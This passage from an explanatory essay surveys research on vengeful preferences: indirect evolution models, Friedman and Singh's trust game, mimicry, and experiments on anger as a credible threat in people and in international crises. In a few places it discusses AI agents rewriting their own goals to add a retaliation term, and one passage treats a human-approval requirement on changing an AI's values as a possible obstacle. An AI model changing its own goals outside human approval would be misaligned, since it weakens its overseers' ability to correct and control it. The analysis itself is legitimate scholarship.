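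An agent might also rule out these remedies by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who, as a precaution, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war made it impossible to reach any humans, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The group thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. It is more worried that an early system, or the people in charge of it, will hastily make a commitment that prevents later systems from doing so.

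## Whether vengeful preferences survive competition

An agent may adopt a retaliation term because it expects to gain by it. But preferences can also spread without anyone choosing them, for example when children pick up a quick temper from their parents. Vengefulness seems unlikely to spread this way. Taking revenge harms the avenger too, so people who are slightly less vengeful but feared just as much should do slightly better and gradually replace the more vengeful. Still milder people should then replace them, and so on until nobody is vengeful enough to deter anyone.

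Economists study this problem with indirect evolution, a method that Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models, people act on their preferences, and the preferences that earn higher material payoffs spread. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) found that mutants with an incentive to return harm had greater reproductive success.

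Whether vengeful preferences survive competition depends a lot on whether people can see them in others. In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) write that Güth and Yaari assumed players recognise each other's preferences, but they doubt that this is usually true, since everyone has a reason to look vengeful.

### Visible preferences

If others can see an agent's preferences, competition doesn't generally favour agents that care only about material payoff. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player, so competition will not eliminate such distortions.

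The two competing firms from the earlier example show why. Each makes 20 units and earns 400. Suppose the first owner rewards his manager slightly for sales, so that the manager makes 22 units. If the rival still made 20, the first firm would earn 396, a loss of 4. But the rival sees the manager's goals and cuts output to 19, which raises the first firm's profit by 22, to 418. If the manager increased output by only half as much, to 21 units, the loss would be only 1, and the rival's response would still add 10.5. A small change in goals moves an agent only slightly away from its best action, so the direct loss is small compared with the gain from the other side's response.

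The trust game is less smooth, because a Self with v = 0.1 does not change Other's behaviour. But visibility still keeps types from becoming milder than the threshold c, because any Self below it loses the whole benefit of trust.

### Hidden preferences

If other agents can't see an agent's preferences, those preferences affect only its own actions, so the best preferences are those that lead to the actions with the highest material payoff. Ely and Yilankaya prove in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* that the population's overall behaviour must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game played for material payoffs.

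Suppose that in the trust game c = 0.5, some Selfs have v = 2, the rest have v = 0, and Other can't tell them apart. A vengeful Self inflicts a harm of 4 on a betrayer, and betrayal brings Other an extra 1, so Other cooperates as long as more than a quarter of Selfs are vengeful. But unvengeful Selfs benefit just as much from this cooperation and lose less when Other betrays by accident, so the vengeful share shrinks until it falls below a quarter. Other then betrays everyone, and both types opt out. Vengeful Selfs still lose more whenever they trust by accident, so they eventually disappear.

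A strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by changing strategy alone, may not survive evolution if players have even a small chance of seeing a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (2017) describes this result, which Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya published in 2007.

Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strict equilibrium, but it can be destabilised by a few mutants who prefer to cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else. If mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, two mutants who recognise each other in 1% of their meetings average 1.01 together, and they never do worse than the others. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* shows that this kind of instability disappears if the signal of an opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, even if players receive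 it every time they meet. Recognising an opponent's preferences occasionally but with certainty can therefore do more to change which preferences survive than receiving a vague signal in every meeting.

### A trust game with mistakes

Friedman and Singh study the middle case, in which Other usually reads Self correctly. They argue that competition will leave only two types of Self, one that is not vengeful and one with v well above c. In their main example, c is 0.5, the vengeful type has v = 2, each player makes the opposite move by accident 5% of the time, and the misperception rate m is 10%. The results depend on how many Selfs are vengeful.

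| Share of vengeful Selfs | What the players try to do | Vengeful Self's average | Unvengeful Self's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.6% | Both types opt out; Other betrays anyone who trusts him | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Only vengeful Selfs trust; Other cooperates if Self looks vengeful | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| 75% or more | Both types trust; Other always cooperates | 0.760 | 0.855 |

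In the second row, Other betrays a vengeful Self that trusts him 14% of the time, either because he mistakes it for an unvengeful one or because he betrays it by accident. Self gets −3 when betrayed and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.44. Because it also opts out by accident 5% of the time, its overall average is 0.418. An unvengeful Self trusts only by accident, and Other then usually betrays it. Vengeful Selfs do much better here, so their share grows.

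When between 13.6% and 75% of Selfs are vengeful, unvengeful Selfs trust some of the time and average 0, while vengeful ones still do better. Above 75%, Other cooperates even with people who look unvengeful. If 750 of 1,000 Selfs are vengeful, he misreads 75 of them as unvengeful and correctly recognises 225 of the 250 who are unvengeful. A quarter of those who look unvengeful would therefore punish betrayal with a harm of 4, which cancels his gain of 1 on average. With a higher share of vengeful Selfs, he would expect to lose by betraying them. Unvengeful Selfs then benefit from others' reputation for revenge without bearing the losses of being vengeful, and they do better than vengeful Selfs by 0.095.

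The vengeful share therefore rises when it is below 75% and falls when it is above. At exactly 75%, Other does equally well whether or not he betrays people who look unvengeful. If he betrays them 7.9% of the time, both types average about 0.733, and neither displaces the other. The mixture lasts because unvengeful Selfs lose more to deliberate betrayals and vengeful ones lose more to accidents.

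Friedman and Singh call this kind of long-run outcome an evolutionary perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Players respond as well as they can to their beliefs and update them correctly. Every surviving type has the same average payoff, and no other type could do better. This resembles a competitive market in which firms enter, leave or change their products until all surviving kinds of firm are equally profitable.

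The trust game also has a long-run equilibrium with no vengeance and no mutual gains. Suppose only 3% of Selfs are vengeful. Out of 1,000 Selfs, Other correctly identifies 27 as vengeful and mistakes 97 unvengeful ones for vengeful. Only about 22% of those who look vengeful would really punish him, so if both types trust only by accident, he betrays every Self that trusts him. Vengeful Selfs then do worse than the others and die out. When the vengeful share is slightly above 0.2%, the better pattern in the second row is also possible, because if only vengeful Selfs trust on purpose, Self's trust is evidence that it would punish Other.

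### Being recognised and paying for it

In the full model, competition also determines how vengeful the vengeful type becomes. A higher v makes Self easier to recognise, so Other betrays it less often, but it also makes Self spend more on revenge after each betrayal. Friedman and Singh assume that the misperception rate is

m = ½ exp(−kv²)

where k measures how clearly people perceive vengefulness. At v = 0, Other is only guessing. As v increases, his mistakes become rarer, and they do so faster if k is large.

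With c at 0.5 and accidents at 5%, their equations give the following long-run mixtures.

| Clarity k | Vengeful type's v | Misperception rate | Share of vengeful Selfs | Average payoff of both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 6.6% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 2.07 | 13.8% | 66% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 18.7% | 71% | 0.75 |

When Other's perception is poor, Self needs a fiercer temper to make Other notice it. Clearer perception therefore makes the vengeful type much milder, and both types do better. Surprisingly, it also leads Other to make more mistakes, because the milder vengeful type is harder to distinguish from the unvengeful one.

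All these values of v are well above 0.5, the minimum needed to deter Other if he could read Self perfectly. They also don't depend on c. If c rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with k at 0.3, the vengeful type's v stays at 2.07, but the type's share rises from 66% to 83%. Each avenger inflicts less harm for the same sacrifice, so deterrence requires more of them.

Friedman and Singh prove that this mixture exists when k is below 0.6, provided accidents aren't too common. The limit on accidents is about 13% when k is 0.1 and 23% when k is 0.5. Some other formulas for misperception also work, but not one in which mistakes decline too slowly as v rises, because Self then gains too little recognition to justify a stronger desire for revenge.

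A weakness of the proof is that its conditions rule out only small changes in v. With k at 0.3, the same formula would give a Self with v = 0.6 an average of 0.73, slightly more than the 0.71 that the two surviving types get. This happens because Other would take this mild Self for vengeful 55% of the time, although he recognizes a completely unvengeful one 86% of the time. Such a large difference seems implausible, and a better account of how people judge mild tempers might remove it. As it stands, the result is convincing only if temperaments change in small steps, though Friedman and Singh do assume that large jumps are rare.

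They also leave open whether a population would return to the mixture after a disturbance. In their simulations of one set of dynamics, a population that started near the mixture seemed to return to it on average over time. They have not shown this in general, and they suspect that many other games have no lasting mixture. In the trust game, which type does better depends on how common each is, whereas a type that always did better would take over.

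### Mimics and the problem of getting started

An unvengeful Self that Other always mistook for vengeful would do better than either type does when recognised. In the main example it would average 0.855, compared with 0.760 for a vengeful Self that Other always recognised and −0.045 for an unvengeful one that he always recognised. Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after a butterfly that looks almost exactly like the Monarch. Monarchs feed on toxic milkweed and taste terrible, so birds leave them alone. Viceroys get the same protection without eating milkweed.

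Mimicry works less well as it becomes more common. If many of the butterflies that look like Monarchs are tasty Viceroys, hungry birds will start to sample them and spit out the bad ones. Both species can persist if Monarchs survive being tasted. Friedman and Singh also mention that Monarchs might migrate ahead of the Viceroys, or that Viceroys might become unpalatable too.

People have more ways to keep mimics out. A gang could require tattoos that are too painful for anyone who isn't tough, and groups can punish outsiders who copy their dress. Members of a small group also learn who is really vengeful. But they still deal with outsiders, who know only the group's reputation. Each member would like to benefit from that reputation without the losses that come with taking revenge, so the group has to reward members who uphold the reputation, for example by giving them higher status and first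 choice of land or fishing spots.

Friedman and Singh regard mimicry as an unsolved problem in large populations without such groups. People who read others better would gain an advantage, but so would better mimics, and the model holds fixed how clearly people read each other. In Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019), the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. A reliable proof of an agent's goals would end mimicry, but people have no equivalent of readable source code.

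Vengefulness is also hard to establish in a population that lacks it. Suppose nobody is vengeful and a Self appears with v = 0.4. Its vengefulness is too weak to deter Other, who betrays it as before whenever it trusts him by accident. It then loses more by taking revenge than its neighbours do, and averages −0.064 compared with their −0.045. If preferences change gradually, selection will push v back to 0 long before it reaches the threshold.

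Friedman and Singh answer that vengefulness may have begun in small groups, where repeated dealings and shunning make even a weak desire for revenge useful. Once v was high enough in these groups, it could also have deterred strangers. An agent that can rewrite its goals doesn't need this intermediate stage because it can raise v from 0 to 2 in one step. But the first agent to do so would still have to convince others who had never met one like it.

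### Why small groups can favour revenge

In small groups, revenge can also spread because it harms competitors. Huck and Oechssler show this in a game where one player proposes how to split a resource of 2. The proposer can offer either half or only a small amount ε. If the other player rejects the offer, both get nothing. Vengeful players reject unfair offers, while the others accept anything. Nobody can tell who is vengeful, but everyone knows how many players are.

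In a group of ten with two vengeful members and ε at 0.1, everyone proposes to everyone else once. With so few vengeful members, the best proposal is the unfair one, which gives the proposer 1.9 if accepted.

- A vengeful player makes nine offers and only the other avenger rejects, so it gets 8 × 1.9, or 15.2. It rejects all nine offers it receives and gets nothing from them.
- An unvengeful player faces two avengers, so it gets 7 × 1.9, or 13.3. It also accepts 0.1 from each of the nine others, for a total of 14.2.

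Vengeful players do better here because they never play against themselves, so each faces one fewer vengeful opponent than an unvengeful player does. Each therefore avoids one rejection, worth 2 − ε, but gives up ε in each of N − 1 games, where N is the size of the group. Vengeful players do better overall if N is less than 2/ε, which here is 20. If ε were 0.5, the limit would be 4, and in a group of ten a vengeful player would total 12 and an unvengeful one 15.

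In groups below the limit, avengers become more common until everyone makes fair offers for fear of rejection. In the group of ten, this takes six avengers. Everyone then gets the same payoff, and selection stops. Huck and Oechssler prove that fair offers prevail in the long run even in a large population, if it consists of groups below this limit. In larger groups, either fair or unfair offers may prevail.

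Huck and Oechssler get the opposite result if evolution acts directly on fixed strategies. Suppose everyone makes fair offers and rejects unfair ones. Players who accept anything then do just as well, since nobody makes unfair offers, and their numbers can grow. Once there are enough of them, players who make unfair offers can spread too. With indirect evolution, proposers notice how many avengers there are and adjust their offers at once, so an increase in avengers brings fairer offers sooner. Whether revenge survives may therefore depend on how intelligently the other side responds to it.

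### Whether competition would make goals alike

Miller and colleagues suggest that fierce competition might drive artificial agents towards almost the same utility function, though they stress that this may not happen. They assume that many agents compete for resources they need to survive, that falling slightly behind is fatal, that all have the same technology, and that they don't agree to limit the competition. Every day, each agent is randomly paired with another. The more weight an agent's goals give to influencing others, the more resources it gets. Agents that keep much weight on their original goals therefore die out, and if one utility function is best for influencing others, all the survivors will end up with it.

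Competition may not give agents the same goals, as Friedman and Singh's trust game shows. All Selfs in the game face the same opponents and the same payoffs, yet competition leaves two types with different goals. The two types can do equally well because each does better when it is rarer. Miller and colleagues recognise this possibility themselves and describe a population of aggressive and passive agents. The division of $100 works in the same way. If 60% of agents insist on $80 and the rest have ordinary goals, either type would do worse than the other if its share grew.

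Putting more weight on influencing others isn't always better. When Other sometimes betrays by accident, a desire for revenge stronger than deterrence and recognition require harms the agent without any benefit. Competition would select against agents that are too vengeful as well as those that are too forgiving. If others can't see an agent's goals, competition may eliminate the retaliation term altogether.

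Competition also acts on goals only through their effects. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) points out that for every surviving type, some mutants with different preferences will behave the same way and do equally well, so the two can coexist. For example, a capped linear term can produce exactly the same revenge as a logarithmic one. A preference for paperclips that never affected how an agent competed or how others treated it would not put the agent at a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues expect such a preference to shrink but probably not to vanish, because an agent that started with it would accept only changes that led to more paperclips.

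The assumption that agents are paired at random also matters. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that an account of indirect evolution is incomplete unless it considers how preferences affect who meets whom and how those meetings in turn shape preferences. If agents could choose their partners, those with compatible goals might deal mainly with each other, and several groups with different goals could survive.

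Competition might still produce uniform goals, but those goals may not serve the survivors well. When more than 75% of Selfs in the trust game are vengeful, the unvengeful ones do better by 0.095. Friedman and Singh assume that such a gap reduces the vengeful share gradually, which gives Other time to start betraying Selfs who look unvengeful. If the gap instead killed vengeful Selfs immediately, as Miller and colleagues' conditions would suggest, they would all die while Other was still cooperating with everyone. The remaining Selfs would all have the same goals, but none could deter Other from betraying them, and their average payoff would fall from 0.855 to −0.045.

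## Anger as a guarantee of threats in humans

People can't give others a readable copy of their goals, but others can often see when they are angry. In the 1980s, the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that anger makes a person's threats believable even when carrying them out would hurt that person, which is roughly what a retaliation term would do for a machine.

Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace the theory back to Schelling. In their example, a buyer makes a very low offer for a house, and the seller flies into a rage, insists on the list price and storms out. A seller who has really lost control will lose the sale rather than lower the price, so the buyer's best choice may be to pay the list price. Unlike the bet that Schelling's house buyer placed, rage involves no third party whom the other side could pay to cancel it.

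### Hirshleifer's and Frank's theories

In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), Hirshleifer models an interaction in which one person acts first and another has the last word. The second person responds with anger or gratitude to what the first has done, without calculating whether the response is worthwhile.

Suppose the first mover can take 6 and leave the second mover 1, or choose a more productive option that gives himself 4 and the second mover 8. Anger makes the second mover give up 1 to destroy 3 of a selfish first mover's income, while gratitude makes the second mover hand 3 to a generous one.

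| Second mover | After the selfish option | After the productive option | First mover's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | 6, 1 | 4, 8 | Selfish |
| Gets angry | 3, 0 | 4, 8 | Productive |
| Feels grateful | 6, 1 | 7, 5 | Productive |

Anger and gratitude each change the first mover's choice. The second mover ends with 8 through anger but only 5 through gratitude, because a promise that works, unlike a threat, still has to be carried out.

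Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) makes a similar case for love, sympathy and jealousy as well as rage, explaining them by their effect on other people. It also considers how people can prove that they have a quick temper, since others must be able to recognise it in advance and its signs must be hard to fake.

Together, the two theories make four claims that researchers can test:

1. Some people predictably get angry when others treat them badly.
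2. Angry people harm the offender even at a loss to themselves.
3. Others can tell in advance who will get angry.
4. They treat those people better as a result.

In Hirshleifer's account, anger must not depend on calculation, whereas Reed and DeScioli argue that emotions respond to benefits and drawbacks. A starving hunter, for example, feels less fear of a dangerous animal. Both views can be right if natural selection shaped anger according to its benefits and drawbacks, including the benefit of being feared, long before the injury. But if an injured person's anger also faded whenever revenge would do them great harm, it would fail to support the threats that would hurt them most to carry out, which depend most on anger.

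### Recognising who will retaliate

*Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) tested the first three claims with the ultimatum game. In this game, which resembles Huck and Oechssler's, both players get nothing if the responder rejects the proposer's division of some money.

At a laboratory in Tilburg, 131 proposers each had €9 to divide with a responder in another room. They could keep €7 and offer €2, or keep €4 and offer €5. Every responder offered €5 accepted. Of the 69 offered €2, 20 rejected it, each giving up €2 to deprive the proposer of €7.

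Before the responders knew anything about the game, the researchers photographed them with neutral faces. They also filmed them acting out emotions, including anger, and reading aloud instructions for replacing a printer cartridge. The researchers then showed 304 observers recruited in Amsterdam pairs of photographs or silent clips. One person in each pair had rejected €2 and the other had accepted it, and the observers had to say which was which.

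Observers who saw photographs were right 54.8% of the time, slightly but reliably better than guessing. Those who saw clips were right 51.7% of the time, which may have been luck. The longer look that clips gave them seems to have drawn their attention to irrelevant cues. The abstract of the published *Predictably Angry* describes observers as 10% better than random guessing, which means they were right about 55% of the time instead of 50%.

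An advantage this small would hardly protect anyone. A proposer who wants only money should offer €2 unless the chance of rejection is above three in seven. In Tilburg, 29% of responders rejected that offer, so it brought in €4.97 on average, compared with €4 for the fair one. If a proposer could see each responder's face and read it correctly 55% of the time, only a third of those who looked like rejecters would really reject, and offering them €2 would still bring in about €4.67. The proposer would have to read faces correctly about 65% of the time before looks alone could get anyone a fair offer.

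It is also not clear that anger caused the rejections. Van Leeuwen and colleagues filmed some responders during the game and used software to measure the anger in their faces just after they saw the offer. The software measured only 25 people who had received the low offer, and six of them rejected it. These six looked angrier on average than the other 19, but the difference was not statistically significant.

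Among the 25, people with more asymmetric faces showed more anger, so the researchers used asymmetry to estimate the anger of the other 44. On this combined measure, rejecters were clearly angrier than accepters. In the photographs, observers picked out the seven angriest rejecters about 62% of the time. However, people with asymmetric faces were also more likely to reject the offer, so the estimated anger of rejecters would have been higher even if anger had not affected their decisions.

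Facial asymmetry is hard to fake, which is one property Frank's theory requires. An observer who always chose the more asymmetric face would have been right 69% of the time. But asymmetry isn't an expression of anger, and 20 rejecters are a small sample for a rule about faces.

Other experiments link anger to costly rejection more directly. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite one by Yamagishi and others in which people rejected low offers even when this reduced their own payoff but not the proposer's. This fits Hirshleifer's idea of an uncalculated reaction. It fits a retaliation term less well, because a proposer who knew that a rejection would not affect him would have no reason to fear it.

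### Whether angry faces change offers

Reed, DeScioli and the psychologist Steven Pinker tested the fourth claim in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014). According to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible* (2014), 870 people took part online. Before dividing a dollar, each proposer saw a clip of the responder with a written demand for either 50% or 70% of the money. An actress played the responder, looking angry in one clip and neutral in the other.

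Proposers offered more if the actress looked angry when the demand was for 70%, but her expression made no difference when it was for 50%. Reed and DeScioli explain that responders often reject offers of less than half even without making a threat, so proposers already believed the smaller demand. The larger one was harder to believe because the responder would have to turn down an even split and get nothing. On their account, anger sways people only by making a doubtful threat credible.

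The comparison is good evidence for this, but it isn't conclusive. A proposer who answers a demand for half by offering half has already given the responder everything she asked for. Fear or a wish to placate her would do little to raise the offer further, so those motives could produce the same pattern.

The 2014 paper calls angry expressions honest signals, but its experiment could not show this because, as van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, the responders were actors who never made a real decision. Proposers also offered more after seeing the angry clip when they were told it showed a "typical responder" and not their own partner. The angry face may therefore have changed what proposers expected of responders in general, without guaranteeing any one person's threat.

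An angry face might also work by making the angry person look stronger. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) accept that the expression is a signal but argue that natural selection shaped its particular muscle movements for this purpose. *Your angry face makes you look stronger* (BPS Research Digest, 2014) describes their experiments with altered faces, in which six of the expression's seven components made a 60-year-old man look stronger.

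*The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* combines the two explanations. An angry face may convey both that its owner intends to use force and how much force to expect. Strength alone doesn't always frighten people. An audience isn't afraid of a bodybuilder flexing in a competition, because nobody expects him to attack. The paper also objects that Reed and his co-authors leave unclear what an angry face commits someone to do.

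Physical strength can't directly explain the results of the ultimatum game, because the responder can only punish the proposer by rejecting the offer, and a rejection costs the proposer the same amount whoever makes it. People may still react to an angry face out of habit, even when the angry person is on the other side of a screen.

Anger has backfired in some experiments. Proposers in *Shall I Show My Emotions?* offered less to responders with angry or disgusted faces than to those with neutral faces, and offered the most to those with happy faces. The paper contrasts this with research by Van Kleef and others in which angry negotiators won larger concessions, and notes that an expression's effect depends on the context and the emotion's target.

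That dependence makes sense if anger works as a conditional threat. A proposer who sees an angry face beside a demand for 70% knows how to avoid a rejection. If he can't tell what the anger is about, he may take it for general hostility and see no point in being generous. Self's unconditional spite failed to deter Other in the trust game for the same reason.

### Faked anger

Reed said the researchers were surprised that the actress's expression worked when it was "literally faked." Calanchini (2016) cites research in which managers who faked anger got more compliance from their subordinates. The Tilburg recordings also cast doubt on the claim that anger is an honest signal. When the researchers asked responders to act angry, the software rated those who later accepted €2 just as angry as those who rejected it.

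However, a signal can survive a lot of faking. In the Tilburg game, proposers should respect an angry face as long as more than three-sevenths of the people who show it would reject €2. If all 20 rejecters showed it, up to 26 of the 49 accepters could copy them and proposers would still do better to respect it. But each accepter would gain €3 by copying, so something has to stop the other 23 from doing the same. Friedman and Singh left this problem of mimicry unsolved for large populations.

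People might hold back from faking anger because others would see through it. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013) distinguished two ways of putting on anger in a negotiation. In surface acting, negotiators display anger they don't feel. In deep acting, they work themselves up until they feel it. The other side demanded more from negotiators who used surface acting than from those who showed no emotion, apparently because surface acting reduced trust. Deep acting led the other side to demand less.

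People who make themselves angry through deep acting are hardly bluffing, because they have changed what they want, at least for a while. Omohundro's agent similarly changes what it wants when it adds a retaliation term. Frank's theory is consistent with people choosing their anger, as long as they can't show it convincingly without feeling it.

The success of the actress's pose suggests that some people can fake anger convincingly. But she had trained to produce the expression, and the proposers saw only a brief clip of her. Ordinary negotiators have less practice and have to keep up the act for longer, in front of someone looking for signs of faking. Faked anger may therefore work well in short encounters with strangers and badly in long negotiations, but these experiments don't compare the two.

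### Angry leaders in international crises

Governments also make threats that would harm their own countries if carried out. In *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, Yoon (2024) studied 184 crises between pairs of states from 1946 to 1996, using leaders' public statements that a US intelligence service had translated at the time. Yoon classed a statement as angry if the leader expressed anger directly or indirectly, insulted the adversary or accused it of wrongdoing. Two assistants who didn't know the study's aim labelled the statements independently. Each leader's anger score was the proportion of their statements in the crisis that were angry.

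Challengers (states trying to change the status quo) that made threats tended to do better if their statements were also angrier. A rise of one standard deviation in anger increased the estimated effect of a threat on the challenger's chance of winning by only about one percentage point. When challengers expressed little anger, their threats had no detectable effect.

Defenders' anger made no clear difference to how well their threats worked. Yoon's explanation is that challengers already expect the state they are challenging to be angry, so they learn little from its outbursts. Defenders were in fact angrier on average, especially at the start of a crisis.

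These results depend partly on what counts as anger. The result for challengers was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level when Yoon left out accusations, or when Yoon left out direct expressions of anger. It held when the measure was a count of words that ordinary people associate with anger. Accusations are a doubtful measure of emotion, because a leader who accuses an adversary of breaking a treaty may be calm. The accusation might strengthen the threat simply by giving a reason for it.

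Yoon found that militarily stronger states were no angrier than weaker ones, and that winners did not become angrier as victory approached. Both findings count against the idea that leaders get angry because they expect to win. But they don't rule out the possibility that leaders who cared more about a dispute were angrier and also more stubborn from the start.

An experiment can separate anger from determination. In May 2023, Yoon asked 1,012 Americans to imagine that a US ship and a Russian ship, both carrying sensitive military technology, had collided in 2040. They estimated how likely Russia was to use force, read a threat from the Russian leader, and then estimated the likelihood again. Half read that he "yells in outrage" and the other half that he spoke calmly.

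| Leader's manner | Estimate before the threat | Estimate after the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 53.1% | 65.2% |
| Calm | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The calm threat made people think Russia was slightly less likely to use force than if its leader had said nothing. Earlier experiments that didn't describe the leader's emotions found that public threats make people think force is more likely. Yoon suspects that people in those experiments pictured an angry leader. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from emphasising that the other leader was calm. PoliSciData's *How Leaders' Anger Makes Threats More Credible*, a summary of a 2025 article by Yoon, reports the stronger conclusion that threats without anger have little credibility.

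Yoon theorizes that an angry leader seems less sensitive to losses from fighting. The respondents drew this inference, since the share who thought the Russian leader would tolerate 3,000 military casualties rose from 48.5% to 59.1%. But this perceived insensitivity accounted for only about 11% of anger's effect on their estimates, and that figure depends on assumptions that may not hold.

Respondents who read about the angry leader also thought that the technology was more valuable to Russia and that the Russian public would be more likely to disapprove if he didn't use force. These would give a leader reasons to carry out a threat even without a desire for revenge. In another of Yoon's experiments, a leader's anger made people at home more concerned about their country's reputation, which could make backing down worse for the leader. Anger may therefore commit leaders partly by changing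 the consequences they face, as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer.

A threat can be more credible without being more successful. The angry leader made respondents more afraid but also more hostile, and the effect on hostility was larger. The experiment measured what respondents expected Russia to do, not whether they would have given in. In the historical crises, leaders tended to be angrier when their adversaries were, so anger may also provoke anger. Each side might then find the other's threats more believable but be less willing to compromise.

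Anger also can't replace the means to carry out a threat. According to reviewers, McManus found in *Statements of Resolve* that adversaries pay close attention to whether a leader has the military and political capacity to follow through. In Yoon's experiment, the leader's anger did not make Russia look any more powerful.

### Seeming mad

Richard Nixon reportedly wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, and called this his madman theory. A reputation for madness could make almost any threat believable, but it may also make the other side doubt that complying would keep it safe.

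In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus uses cases including Hitler and Khrushchev to argue that seeming to have extreme preferences about one particular issue can help a leader, but seeming irrational in general is much less useful. Her statistical study *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) found that a reputation for madness harmed a leader's ability to deter challenges, and could help in a crisis only under certain conditions.

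The trust game shows why. Suppose Self always inflicts a harm of 1.2 on a betrayer but also, with probability q, inflicts it on an Other who has cooperated. Other gets 0.8 by betraying and 1 − 1.2q by cooperating, so he cooperates only if q is less than one-sixth. If the harm is 4, he gets −2 by betraying and 1 − 4q by cooperating, so he cooperates as long as q is less than three-quarters. But once q is above one-quarter, he loses on average even when he cooperates, and would be better off having nothing to do with Self. A state that can't avoid a dangerous neighbour may decide to arm itself or attack first.

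## Other explanations of anger, and how anger compares with a provable term

Hirshleifer and Frank argue that people get angry because a known temper makes others treat them better. Anger might instead be a reaction to disappointment, a way of bargaining for better treatment, or a defence against exploitation that works together with forgiveness. More than one of these explanations could be right, since disappointment may set anger off while the others describe what it achieves. But they differ on when an angry person will retaliate, which affects how closely anger resembles a retaliation term.

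### Anger as frustration

*Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2019) builds on an old idea in psychology, that people become aggressive when something blocks a goal they expected to reach. In its model, a person's desire to harm someone grows with the gap between what they expected and the most they can still get.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, apply the model to a game about dividing $20. The first mover can share, keeping $7 and leaving the second mover $13, or grab $17 and leave her $3. If he grabs, she can accept this or punish him, in which case both get nothing. Her utility is

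U = y − θFx

where y is her money, x is his, F is her frustration and θ measures how prone she is to anger.

Suppose she was sure he would share, so she expected $13. After he grabs, she can get at most $3, so her frustration is 10. Accepting gives her a utility of 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, and punishing gives her 0. She therefore punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. If she had been sure he would grab, her frustration would be zero and she would accept, however large θ was.

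This works like a linear retaliation term in which each dollar of harm is worth θF to her, except that its strength depends on what she believed beforehand and what she planned to do. If she planned to punish a grab, she expected to get nothing from one, so a grab disappoints her less. With θ at 0.05, she punishes if her frustration is above about 3.5.

| Chance she gave to sharing | Frustration if she planned to accept | Frustration if she planned to punish | What she does after a grab |
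|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Accepts |
| 40% | 4 | 2.2 | Punishes about 26% of the time |
| 80% | 8 | 7.4 | Punishes |

At 40%, she can't stick to either plan. If she plans to accept, a grab will frustrate her enough to make her punish, but if she plans to punish, a grab won't frustrate her enough to follow through. The only plan she can keep is to punish about 26% of the time.

### How a threat can make itself credible

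Dufwenberg and colleagues find that this game has two pure-strategy equilibria if θ is above 3/170. In one, the first mover shares because the second mover expects him to and would punish a grab. In the other, the second mover expects a grab and would accept it, so he grabs. A message can move the players from the second equilibrium to the first.

Suppose she writes, "If you grab, I will punish you." If he believes her, he will share, and if she thinks he believes her, she expects $13 instead of $3. A grab would therefore frustrate her by 10 and make her want to punish him, so he was right to believe her. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium in which she threatens, he shares, and he would have grabbed if she had said nothing. The argument works only if she measures her disappointment against what she expected after sending the message, not before.

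However, this reasoning is circular. If she thinks he will ignore the message, she still expects $3, so a grab doesn't frustrate her and the threat is empty. She wants to carry out the threat partly because she expected him to believe it. An agent with a retaliation term would want to punish a grab whether or not anyone had believed its threat.

A threat could also anger the person who receives it. Dufwenberg and colleagues consider a first mover who was looking forward to $17 and grabs out of spite when he learns that he won't get it. They prove that no pure-strategy equilibrium of their game includes mutual frustration of this kind, but people who misjudge each other could still frustrate each other.

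### The threat experiment

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the theory on 294 people at Virginia Tech. Each participant played 20 rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each time. Grabbing always gave the first mover $10 more than sharing, and punishing cost the second mover between $1 and $5, depending on the round. In half the rounds, the first mover had to grab twice before the second mover could respond. In half the sessions, second movers could send a message of up to 140 characters, either before the first move or, in the longer game, after the first grab.

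First movers shared 40.76% of the time without messages and 58.20% of the time with them. Just over half of the messages contained a threat. In the shorter game, first movers shared after 65.84% of the threats and 46.42% of the other messages. When first movers grabbed instead, second movers who had threatened punished 43.07% of the time (59 of 137), compared with 17.65% (33 of 187) for those who had sent other messages.

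Second movers chose whether to threaten, so this gap may partly reflect differences between those who threatened and those who didn't. People who described themselves as more willing to punish unfair offers sent more threats. Second movers also punished about 30% of grabs whether or not they could send messages, as we would expect if messages only revealed who was going to punish anyway.

Two other results suggest that threats did more than this. People were more likely to punish in rounds where they had threatened than in others, though they may have threatened when they already meant to punish. The researchers also asked every second mover in the shorter game how likely she was to punish a grab, and the average answer was 38% without messages and 45% with them. This comparison doesn't depend on who threatened or whose partner grabbed. But second movers in the message sessions said afterwards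 that they were more willing to take revenge, so the groups may have differed from the start.

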